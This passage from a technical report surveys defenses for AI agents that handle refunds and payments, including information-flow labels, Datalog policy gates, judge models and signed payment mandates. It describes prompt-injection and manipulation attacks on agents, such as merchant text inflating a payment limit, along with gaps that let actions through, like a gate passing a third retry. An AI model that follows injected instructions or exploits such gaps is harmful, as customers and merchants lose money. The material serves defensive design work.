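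The remaining check was a commercial-style guard named SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a language model that judges doubtful requests. When a separate program sent the approved requests, the guard let a secret through in both runs of one attack because the scanner didn't flag the request, so it never reached the judge. Of the 18 requests in the experiment that reached the judge, 12 produced no usable verdict because the model hit its output limit. The guard refused these, which is safer than letting them through. In a replay with a higher limit, the judge returned a verdict on all 18.

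Singh and Srinivasa measured disclosures from what the receiving servers had stored rather than from the controls' own logs. But in one of the smaller tests, their detector initially missed three disclosures, which they found when they rechecked the stored messages. Tests this small are better evidence of how content checks fail than of how often they fail.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control systems instead label each piece of data, keep the labels attached as the agent combines and rewrites it, and check them when the agent tries to act. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the aim for agents as preventing untrusted data from having unauthorized influence over tool calls and other consequential actions. It lists CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, among the systems that do this.

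*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

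CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which a retailer can't do with messages from strangers. The trusted request would have to come from the retailer, for example "find the order in the newest message, look it up and email the sender about it". The privileged model turns this request into a plan without reading the message. If the message contains an instruction to send the customer list elsewhere, the plan has no step that would do so.

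The message can still affect the values that the plan uses. Suppose the sender gives the number of Ana's order instead of their own. The quarantined model extracts the number, and the interpreter looks up the order, whose permitted readers are Ana and the support staff. The plan then tries to email the details to the sender, but the rule denies the call because the sender isn't a permitted reader. A check of only the tool's name, or of whether the agent may send email, would have allowed the call.

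Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Singh and Srinivasa cite CaMeL's original result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in messaging, banking, travel and office work, some with injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension of it, which checks a plan before any tool runs, on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks. Using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger model would probably fix many of those, but the blocked tasks are harder to fix because the rules themselves prohibited the plans.

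*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a successor that relaxes CaMeL's strict separation. The agent writes its actions as programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program before it runs if the program contains a forbidden kind of action. A running program carries a label that changes with everything it reads. After it reads data from an untrusted website, it has only the permissions that the retailer, or whoever writes the rules, has given to that website. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, an ELBA agent can therefore read a message and then decide what to do next, though with fewer tools available.

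Zhou and colleagues tested both systems on AgentDojo's messaging tasks with four recent models. With the rules on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. The attacks were too weak to test security, since every model resisted all 105 of them even with the rules off. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by changing the system so that any part of the agent that read an injected instruction received it as its task. The table gives the results of 735 runs per model in each configuration.

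| Model | Attacks resisted, rules off | Attacks resisted, rules on | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 100% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 100% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 100% | 67% | 40% |

The perfect scores are more convincing than most in this field because the test assumed that the attacker already controlled part of the agent. Still, they show only that no attack got past these particular rules on one small set of tasks. The rules also lowered the completion rate for legitimate work by 23 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting actions that satisfy such rules go ahead and having a person review the others. The retailer would then again rely on a manager's attention, though for fewer requests.

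Some of the lost work comes from labels that spread too far. If an agent reads 20 orders to find out whether a batch of kettles was faulty, a cautious system attaches all 20 customers' labels to the agent's conclusion. The agent then can't tell Ana that the batch was faulty, even though that statement contains no customer's data. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and describes a method that estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call. The method removed more of the excess labels than any of seven competing methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. It also kept the labels on almost all of the attack cases. But the estimate can be wrong, so the retailer would give up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

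*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that labels records by owner and, from outside the agent's model, intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Fixed rules classify the destination and track which protected records are involved. Only when the rules can't settle whether a proposed text reveals a record does a separate language model compare the two. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so a persuasive customer has less opportunity to influence it. Across eight kinds of attack, 0 to 3.3% of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defense.

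That is a much smaller loss of useful work than ELBA's, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Shim and colleagues studied attempts to talk an agent into disclosing information and excluded prompt injection, which they leave to other defenses. A support agent has to deal with both.

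## Experiments on refunds and account changes: how well the check decides

When a layer checks a proposed refund, it can mistakenly allow one that the retailer's policy forbids or refuse one that the policy permits. The second mistake, a false refusal, leaves a customer with a faulty product and no refund. If this happens often, someone will probably loosen the rules.

A layer can decide whether to allow an action by using fixed rules or a second model. Fixed rules compare typed arguments, such as an amount or an order number, with the retailer's records, so they can use only facts that someone has put into a field. A second model, which AgentBouncer uses for system calls, can interpret a rambling complaint, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

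### One refund rule, from prose to code

A retailer's policy might read: "We refund damaged items within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid, to the original card." For an order with one item, a simplified check could look like this.

```
def check_refund(call, login, order, ledger, today):
    if login.customer != order.customer:   return "refuse"
    if not order.damage_reported:          return "refuse"
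    if days(order.delivered, today) > 30:  return "refuse"
    if call.card != order.card:            return "refuse"
    if call.amount <= 0:                   return "refuse"
    if ledger.refunded(order) + call.amount > order.price:
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

The code is short, but it depends on facts from many places.

| Fact | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Order number, amount and card for this refund | The agent, in the tool call |
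| Identity of the person writing | The login system |
| Owner of the order and price paid | The order database |
| Card used for the purchase | The payment service |
| Earlier refunds on the order | The ledger |
| Delivery date | The delivery firm |
| Today's date | The layer's own clock |
| Damage to the item | The customer |

Ana Ruiz's $38 kettle arrived on May 4. If the agent proposes a $380 refund on May 20, the last comparison blocks it. The check also blocks a $38 refund to a different card and a second $38 refund to the original card. It allows the first $38 refund to the original card whether or not the kettle is broken, because the damage field contains whatever Ana told the agent.

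Two of the checks, for logging in and for earlier refunds, aren't in the written policy, presumably because any human employee would take them for granted. It's also unclear whether "the price paid" includes postage, and a missing delivery date has to lead to either a refusal or a guess. A programmer who settles these questions is making policy, so whoever owns the refund policy should read the code or a plain description of it.

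The check can also fail when the rule and the refund tool use different units. If the rule treats an amount of 3800 as cents and the tool treats it as dollars, the rule checks a $38 refund but the tool pays $3,800.

### Customer-service policy as rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that applies rules of this sort before each tool call. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. If any rule denies an action, FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason, even if another rule would allow the action.

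They tested it on τ²-bench, a successor to the simulated customer-service conversations that Khan used. Its retail and airline policies contain hundreds of lines of English, which Palumbo and colleagues turned into several dozen rules for each business. In retail, the agent must read an order and get the customer's confirmation before changing it. Refunds may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. If two customers log in during one conversation, the agent can act only for the first, which prevents some of the confused-deputy problems that Hardy described.

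A language model can translate the requirements from English into rules, but it may drop a clause or invent a condition. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Their own rules left out the requirement that the agent make only one tool call at a time. In retail, the agent broke this requirement in about a fifth of its tool-calling turns, both with and without FORGE. The same requirement would have helped with the parallel refunds and credits in Khan's experiments.

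Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted each of 114 retail and 50 airline tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents' instructions included the full written policy in both conditions, but FORGE still refused at least one call in 131 of 1,368 retail trials and 68 of 600 airline trials. The table gives the reasons for the 153 refused retail calls, some of which were refused for more than one reason.

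| Reason for refusal | Calls |
|---|---|
| Agent had not checked that the product was available | 29 |
| Customer had not confirmed the change | 27 |
| Item list was incomplete or included unchanged items | 27 |
| Refund destination broke the policy | 24 |
| Customer had not logged in | 18 |
| Order's status ruled out the action | 15 |
| An earlier change had locked the order | 15 |
| Customer had not given or confirmed the reason for cancelling | 11 |
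| Gift card balance was a problem | 9 |

These are mostly procedural mistakes, as one would expect from capable models serving ordinary customers. The 24 mistakes about refund destinations matter most for a retailer because they involve money going to the wrong place. In the airline tasks, the largest group was 42 attempts to cancel bookings that didn't qualify.

### What enforcement did to ordinary work

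A layer that refuses actions might be expected to leave more tasks unfinished. On these tasks the average went slightly the other way.

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, success in a single trial | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, success in all four trials | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Airline, success in a single trial | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, success in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% |

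The gains probably came about because each refusal included a reason, and the agent then did the task properly. The agent still completed the task in 108 of the 131 retail trials where FORGE refused something. On the strictest airline measure, GPT-5.2 rose from 34% to 62%, but Gemini fell from 76% to 68%. Palumbo and colleagues attribute differences on tasks without a refusal to chance, and most of Gemini's airline tasks had no refusal.

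The same figures show that wrong refusals ruined at most 23 of 1,368 retail trials, or 1.7%, because those were the only trials in which FORGE refused something and the task then failed. Some of those 23 probably failed for other reasons. This limit applies to rules that match the policy the benchmark scores against, so a refusal usually pushed the agent toward the scored answer. A real retailer's customers will bring cases that nobody thought of when writing the policy.

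Task success also misses many violations, because the benchmark mostly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In 17 trials without FORGE, the retail agents looked up products before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. An agent can also change an address in the wrong order, or without asking, and still leave the database correct. A retailer that measures its agent only by resolved cases would overlook the same mistakes.

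With 32 agents running at once, the median decision under the rules took less than a millisecond, and the average cost of a task rose by less than 4%. Writing several dozen rules and keeping them up to date is probably the larger expense.

### Adding a model's judgment

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines both kinds of check. A language model reads the written policy once, in advance, and produces a Python function and a list of yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes the database. The function checks the records for violations. The questions are about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling.

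When the agent proposes a change, the function runs and a separate model, Kev, answers the questions with probabilities. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the change fails either check, the agent gets the reason and can try again.

One small experiment separates the two. GPT-4.1 attempted the 50 airline tasks once under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
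|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Gate flags every change once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

Code accounts for most of the improvement. The gap between code alone and the full gate is two tasks, which could easily be luck.

A test on 260 proposed airline changes that were already labeled, 101 as wrong and 159 as correct, gives a clearer measure of Kev's own accuracy. Its questions caught 32 of the wrong changes and flagged 2 of the correct ones. It flagged so few because the 5% threshold lets it object only when it is nearly certain. A looser threshold would catch more wrong changes but also refuse more legitimate ones. Kev would still have missed 42 of the wrong changes even if it had answered every question correctly. The questions came from the policy, and those changes complied with the policy but weren't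 what the customer had asked for, such as a retailer's allowed refund issued for the wrong kettle.

Checks written in code also refuse some correct changes. The first version of the Python functions flagged 11.3% of correct changes on airline tasks held back for testing. Some functions had read an error message as a customer record, and others had used a record that a later lookup had replaced. The language model then reviewed examples of the flagged changes and fixed the bugs it found, which cut the rate to 1.4%. The refund rule above could also wrongly refuse a refund if the order lookup failed and the code treated the failure as an order with no delivery date. A retailer can find most such bugs by running the rules on past cases without enforcing them.

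Using Kev as the judge cost an estimated $0.0015 to $0.0017 per airline task, compared with about $0.02 for GPT-4.1. Each request to Kev occupied a graphics processor for 2.7 seconds, thousands of times longer than a decision in FORGE took. The smaller versions of Kev cost less but performed worse on long conversations. On inputs over about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the middle-sized version caught 2 of 32 wrong changes, while the full version caught 11.

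JevAct has a serious gap as a control on money because it gives the agent two chances to revise a change and then lets the next proposal through without a check. An agent that keeps proposing $380 would therefore succeed on the third attempt. This makes sense for a tool meant to improve reliability, because a mistaken judge can't block the agent forever, but a retailer would have to change the last step so that the proposal is refused or sent to a person.

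It's also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from judging correctly. When the agent was gpt-oss-120b, asking it to reconsider every change helped as much as the full gate. In telecom support, where JevAct mainly stopped agents from giving up too early, all eight agents improved, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

### Checking where a value came from

A refund to an unfamiliar account is suspicious if the account number came from an email and ordinary if the customer typed it in after logging in. The refund call has the same arguments in both cases, but FORGE can distinguish them because it records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action.

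Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules of this kind on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tasks with injected instructions that CaMeL's designers also used. The first set came from the information-flow system FIDES and refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. The second checked each argument and accepted a destination if it came from the user's request or another trusted source. They also tested a simpler defense in which a language model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

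| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Model chooses the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules on everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules on each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with about the same level of protection. The agent still completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks than with the reminder alone, and much of that loss must be false refusals. These general security rules contained no information about what each task required, unlike the rules in τ²-bench, which described how to do the job.

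Progent, an earlier system, also applies fixed rules to tool calls, but Palumbo and colleagues classify it as a design that doesn't trace how earlier events led to a call. It could limit the amount of a refund, for example, but enforcing a rule about where the account number came from requires that history.

The attacks in this comparison were all of one standard type from the benchmark, and nobody adapted them to the rules. Rewording an injected instruction wouldn't change a rule's decision, but an attacker who knew the rules could look for a harmful action that they permit. The success rates below 1% therefore may not hold against determined attackers.

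### Callers who lie

The customers in τ²-bench make honest requests, even when they push for exceptions. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) replaces them with simulated callers who try to get a banking agent to do something unsafe. The agent has 17 tools for actions such as moving money and changing PINs, and works under 698 internal policy documents. No external layer checks its actions, so the results show how much such a layer would have to catch.

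Four models each attempted 107 tasks once. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed safe in 64.5% of them, and the weakest, gpt-oss-120b, in 49.5%. These results are preliminary. A language model graded the transcripts without checking the actual account changes, so it may have passed some conversations in which the agent did something harmful. The tests included no honest callers, so nobody measured false refusals. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, whose gateway carried the test traffic.

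The results varied widely by type of fraud. Across the four models, the agents were safe in 30 of 36 attempts at card fraud, where the bank has precise rules about locks and PINs. They were safe in 16 of 36 cases of first-party fraud, in which customers make false claims about their own accounts, and in only 5 of 36 cases involving money mules, who pass someone else's illicit money through an account.

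Pai and Xian report results by type of fraud rather than by the fact that decides each case, so the division below is an inference from their task descriptions.

| Unsafe action | Fact that decides it | Could a fixed rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an account with a different owner, where policy requires the same one | Account ownership | Yes |
| Cash limit $10 above the maximum | Requested limit | Yes |
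| Use of a new role during its 48-hour delay | Time of the change | Yes |
| Activation of a card after repeated failures | Log of failed attempts | Yes, if the layer keeps the log |
| Ordinary-looking transfer after the caller has revealed whose money it is | A remark in the conversation | Only if someone or something records the remark |
| Disputed charge that the account history contradicts | Past transactions | Often |
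| Payment that a deceived customer sincerely requests | What the customer has been told | No |

A rule over typed arguments would settle the first four rows, including cases in which an agent overlooks a $10 difference. Because the rule would run before every transfer, it also wouldn't depend on the agent finding the right policy page. Gemini 3.6 Flash was safe in 64.5% of tasks when it received the relevant documents and 51.0% when it had to find them itself.

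A second model seems most useful for the row about a revealed owner. It could check the conversation for one thing, such as whether the caller has said that the money belongs to someone else, and record the answer as a fact. The model might miss the remark, but if it caught it, a fixed rule could block the transfer for the rest of the session, however the caller phrased later requests.

In the last row, the bank's records show nothing wrong. The customer is genuine, has logged in, owns the account and wants to pay. A model might notice something odd about the story, but the agents in this test were also capable models and often didn't. As with the claim for an intact kettle, a rule needs a fact that isn't in the records, which could come from calling the customer on a known number.

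### Testing the decision procedure itself

A rule can pass every test its author writes and still have bugs. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied this problem in a gate that checks file commands on Linux. The gate receives each command as a structured action (what to do, to which file, in which area of the disk) and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". The testing method also applies to refunds, although they are very different from file commands.

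The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed set correctly. Jing, who built the gate, points out that rules tuned to a fixed set of cases can pass that set. He therefore also introduced 50 deliberate faults into the gate's code, one at a time, and reran the tests to see whether any result changed. The tests detected 46 of the 50 faults.

Three of the four undetected faults revealed missing test cases. For example, no test used a declared path that ran through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), so a gate that handled such paths wrongly would have passed. Whether the tests caught the fourth fault depended on which files happened to be in the test directory. The 92% score therefore measures how well the tests detect faults, and is only weak evidence of how often the gate errs in use.

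The same exercise would work for the refund rule, and takes an afternoon for a rule of a dozen lines. If a programmer deletes the term for earlier refunds and every test still passes, nobody has tested a second refund on the same order. Changing "> 30" to "> 31" should also make a test fail.

Jing then ran 65 test scripts, eight of them harmless. Without the gate, 25 scripts had an effect that the policy forbade. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts ran. Under the same policy, the Linux access control AppArmor allowed 8 of the 25 forbidden effects, partly because permission to write in an area includes permission to destroy what is there.

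The eight harmless scripts ran only because the gate blocked "deny" and let "ask" through. When it blocked both, it stopped all eight and prevented no additional harm. Every "ask" had come from comments and other boilerplate in the scripts. Once Jing removed this text before the check, the stricter setting blocked no harmless scripts. Similarly, if a retailer sends every uncertain refund to a manager, the queue could fill with cases that are uncertain only because of how the harness formats them.

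Cases from outside the fixed set were more revealing. Among 216 older cases written for Windows and converted to Linux, the gate allowed 30 that it should not have allowed under the original expectations. Jing traced 20 of these to the conversion and considers only the other 10 possible blind spots. The work also uncovered a serious bug. When the gate couldn't parse a command, it produced an empty list of targets and let the command through. Jing fixed this by making the gate refuse commands it can't parse. In the refund rule, the equivalent would be code that treats an unreadable amount as zero, which is one reason to refuse amounts of zero.

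Some limits come from the design. The gate doesn't carry information from one statement to the next, can't work out what a symbolic name refers to without a path, and doesn't detect effects outside the file system, such as a refund.

Jing also gave the same commands to three language models through a reseller, but could not confirm which models answered. Of 99 commands that the gate rejected and that were originally expected to be rejected, the models would have run 4%, 24% and 53% immediately. They refused none of 40 commands that the gate allowed, but referred between 18% and 65% of those to a person. The comparison favors the gate because he chose the 99 commands partly based on its answers. Even so, a tenfold difference between models is a reason to test a particular model before relying on it as a judge.

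### When the executed action differs from the checked one

A correct decision also depends on the approved action being the one that is carried out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, found that commands to a computer's shell, the program that runs typed instructions, are often altered before they run. Several pieces of software pack and unpack the command between the model and the program that acts on it, and each can change it. For instance, one may strip quotation marks and another may cut off a long text.

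They examined 47,828 shell calls from the everyday work of six developers on Windows. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences (backslash codes for special characters) or long text. Simpler commands arrived intact, so the share of all calls is lower. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten harnesses they measured altered some calls.

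Nobody had attacked these systems. A log of approved calls wouldn't help find the fault either, because it records what the model sent. When Yang and colleagues had failures judged from such records, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the software in between had caused more than half.

A refund with three typed arguments gives the software much less to garble than a page of code, so the three-tool agent is probably less exposed than the version that writes programs. But the $3,800 kettle refund in the units example is the same kind of failure, because the rule and the tool both worked as written but interpreted one value differently. Yang and colleagues repair shell calls by passing them in a form that the faulty step can't alter, and refuse those they can't deliver intact. The retailer could run the rule on the refund server, using the exact amount, currency and card that the server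 is about to send to the payment service.

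## Payment protocols and rules: checks by banks, card networks and merchants

The retailer itself runs the rule on the refund server, and an engineer who adds another server may forget to install the rule there. Banks, card networks and payment services can run their own checks. These are harder to bypass because these companies keep the accounts and the agent has no access to the computers that run the checks.

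A bank's check, like a cap at the payment service, doesn't cover store credit or an account at another bank, and the bank has little context for the payments it does check. Payment companies are trying to supply some of this context through signed records of what a user allowed an agent to do.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for agents that buy things on a user's behalf. It relies on mandates, signed records of what the user authorized the agent to buy or pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on it now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards.

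Suppose Ana Ruiz asks a shopping agent to buy her a new kettle from the retailer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the kettle and arranges the purchase, and the retailer, as merchant, sells it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen that shows Ana what she is about to approve and must work without a language model. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in deterministic code.

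If Ana is present to approve the purchase, it goes as follows.

1. The agent puts a $38 kettle in a cart, and the retailer signs a record of the checkout, which commits it to the item and price.
2. A hash function turns this signed record into a digest, a short string that would be different if anyone changed the record.
3. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which covers what Ana is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers how she is paying. Both contain the digest.
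4. The trusted surface shows Ana the contents, and her approval produces the signed mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential for this checkout.
6. The retailer checks the checkout mandate and compares its digest with the checkout that the retailer signed.
7. The payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout and collects $38.
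8. The retailer and the processor return signed receipts.

The digest ties both mandates to the same checkout. If C is the signed checkout record and H is the hash function, both mandates contain H(C). Suppose the agent tries to use Ana's payment mandate for a different checkout, C′, at $380. H(C′) doesn't match H(C), so the verification fails. For the same reason, the retailer can't raise the price after Ana approves. The retailer's signature also has to include a random element, so that nobody can work out what a digest stands for by looking it up in a table of likely purchases.

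The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the shopping itself, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the retailer's authorization. The signature on the mandate therefore covers the retailer's signature too, which makes it hard for either side to produce a different version of the deal later.

### Buying while the user is away

Ana may prefer to tell the agent to buy the kettle if the price drops below $35 this week. No checkout exists yet, so she approves two open mandates that state her conditions. When the price falls to $34, the agent fills in two closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so someone who copies them can't use them without the key.

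| Mandate | Open form | Closed form | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | This model of kettle | This kettle in this signed checkout | Retailer |
| Payment | Less than $35, paid to this retailer | $34 for the checkout with this digest | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |

The retailer and the credential provider compare the closed mandates with Ana's conditions. If the agent tries to pay $38, the credential provider should refuse, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the retailer can also ask Ana to confirm the purchase if her request is too vague, and any party, including the bank that issued her card, can require an extra identity check.

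One company may hold several of the five roles. For example, the shopping agent's provider can also run the trusted surface and act as the credential provider. The checks then still run outside the model, but the company that built the agent also decides whether to release the payment credential.

AP2's mandates authorize purchases, so a retailer would use them when it sells to other people's agents or when its own purchasing agent orders stock. The mandates wouldn't check the refunds that its support agent issues.

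### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed these exact contents. If the verifier has good reason to connect the key with Ana, the signature is also strong evidence that she approved them, but it is no evidence that the agent chose well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman also points out that a signature can't prove the agent was free of outside incentives, such as a fee from the hotel.

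Mandates could cover more of this if they recorded more of what the user wants. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which a merchant could check because it knows which of its fares are refundable. A request for "a nice hotel near the beach" is hard to check unless the user first turns it into a distance and a rating.

Another problem is that the retailer may never receive the user's instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the retailer accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token from a permission the user gave weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent.

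AP2 should prevent this purchase because the user never approved a mandate for it, but only if the retailer requires AP2 for every order from an agent. An agent that can log in to the user's account and pay with a saved card may look just like the user, and an ordinary checkout doesn't require a mandate. Complete mediation is therefore still a problem, but now at the retailer rather than on the agent's machine.

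The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. In the shirt case, the dispute would remain even if each company kept perfect records.

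### Manipulation before the signature

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) covers what can go wrong before anyone signs. It divides an AP2 purchase into five phases, describes five ways to arrange the agents and tools, and lists 48 threats. No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated the eight threats they had rated "high".

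In the demonstration closest to this report's question, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its product terms and price quote that the purchase may need some headroom. The agent prepares an open mandate for up to $80 that doesn't restrict who may receive the money. Another part of the agent should have flagged this, but a change to its written instructions had made it too lenient. The trusted surface shows the $80 limit, and the user accepts the explanation. The merchant then charges $80, with valid signatures throughout and every payment check passed.

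The proposed repair is mostly fixed code. The trusted surface would reject any mandate whose maximum exceeds the user's own limit. It would also display the exact maximum and reject a mandate that doesn't restrict the payee, unless the user had explicitly agreed to that. The merchant could still report a higher price, but its text could not justify a higher limit. These checks work for amounts and payees, but they would not prevent mistakes such as booking the hotel that is too far from the beach.

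The other four demonstrations concern weaknesses in the surrounding systems.

| Weakness | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| A shared tool server recognizes callers by their connection, so one company can act in another's role | Every call carries a signature over the caller's identity, role and transaction |
| A credential provider keeps several merchants' payment tokens together without recording whose they are | Each token names its merchant, and the provider checks this before releasing it |
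| The agent accepts a lookalike service that uses an older, weaker version of the protocol | The agent accepts only an exact match and otherwise abandons the purchase |
| The shopping agent supplies its own assessment of how risky the payment is | The provider accepts only a signed assessment from an authorized source |

The first two are versions of Hardy's confused deputy, in which a program with real authority uses it for the wrong party. They also limit the benefit of checking at the payment company, because even though an agent can't easily bypass a credential provider, the provider can still release a payment token to the wrong merchant.

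The threshold for a "high" rating is a score of 7.0. Each threat's score is 0.97 × (B + A) / 2, where B is a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10 and A is the sum of ten factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use. The factor of 0.97 reflects that the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Merchant text that manipulates the agent has a B of 8.3 and an A of 6.5, so it scores 7.2. Reusing a mandate has a higher B of 8.9, but with a single agent its A is only 4.0, so it scores 6.3 and is rated medium. A retailer that cares more about losses than about agent-specific factors might well rank mandate reuse above manipulation by merchant text.

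The scores seem fairly reproducible. One person assigned the original scores, and when eight others applied the same method to a selection of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the originals. This agreement doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in an AP2 system. It found 14 of the 18 in their own test system. The four it missed all belong to the group in which someone manipulates what the agent reads or decides, so the mandate no longer matches what the user wanted. Those are also the weaknesses that signatures can't detect. The study covered only AP2 and didn't test whether a card network or the user's bank would have refused any of the payments.

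### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) examines how mandates are used after they are signed in the first version of AP2. If an agent sends a valid mandate for a $38 kettle, gets no reply and sends it again, a verifier that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it both times. The verifier may also accept a mandate meant for one merchant when someone presents it at another that uses the same payment processor.

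Their remedy has two parts. When the user authorizes a payment, the mandate records a digest of its context:

SHA256(task, agent, merchant, permitted action)

SHA256 is a standard hash function. When the mandate arrives, the verifier computes the digest again from the actual request and refuses the payment if the two digests differ. The mandate also contains a nonce, a value that the verifier accepts only once. The verifier checks and records the nonce in one indivisible step, which is also necessary for a shared refund budget.

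Lan and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together in a simulation.

| Checks | Same mandate used again | Mandate used for another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | accepted | accepted |
| With the context digest | accepted | refused |
| With the nonce | refused | accepted |
| With both | refused | refused |

With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack and refused no legitimate payment. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests per second. Perfect results are less surprising here than in a test of a language model, because checking whether a nonce is on a list has a definite answer. The merchant was a mock-up, and the researchers wrote the weaker verifier themselves, based on their reading of the specification. Version 0.2 has since added defenses against reuse.

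Their verifier stores a nonce for 60 seconds, which is enough if the mandate expires within that time, but Ana's open mandate lasts a week. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't buy two kettles on one approval. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. The companies that check the mandate should keep their own record of its use for the whole week. Aviv and colleagues list this as a security requirement, along with a running total when a mandate permits several purchases.

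Lan and colleagues' verifier, like any gateway, checks only the requests that pass through it, unless the merchant or processor runs it as a condition of payment. They acknowledge that either way, it can't stop a manipulated agent that has obtained a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

### Limits on a payment credential

The retailer's refund key works for any refund until someone cancels it. A payment credential under AP2 is much narrower, because the processor must verify that it belongs to the current checkout. The credential can include the closed payment mandate so that the processor can check this. An attacker who steals the credential for Ana's $34 kettle shouldn't be able to buy anything else with it.

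The open mandate behind it can limit the amount, the payee and the time.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | A $380 charge under a $35 limit | A poor kettle for $34 |
| Permitted payees | Payment to a stranger | A bad purchase from a permitted shop |
| Expiry time | Use of a forgotten mandate next month | A purchase on Friday that the user stopped wanting on Tuesday |

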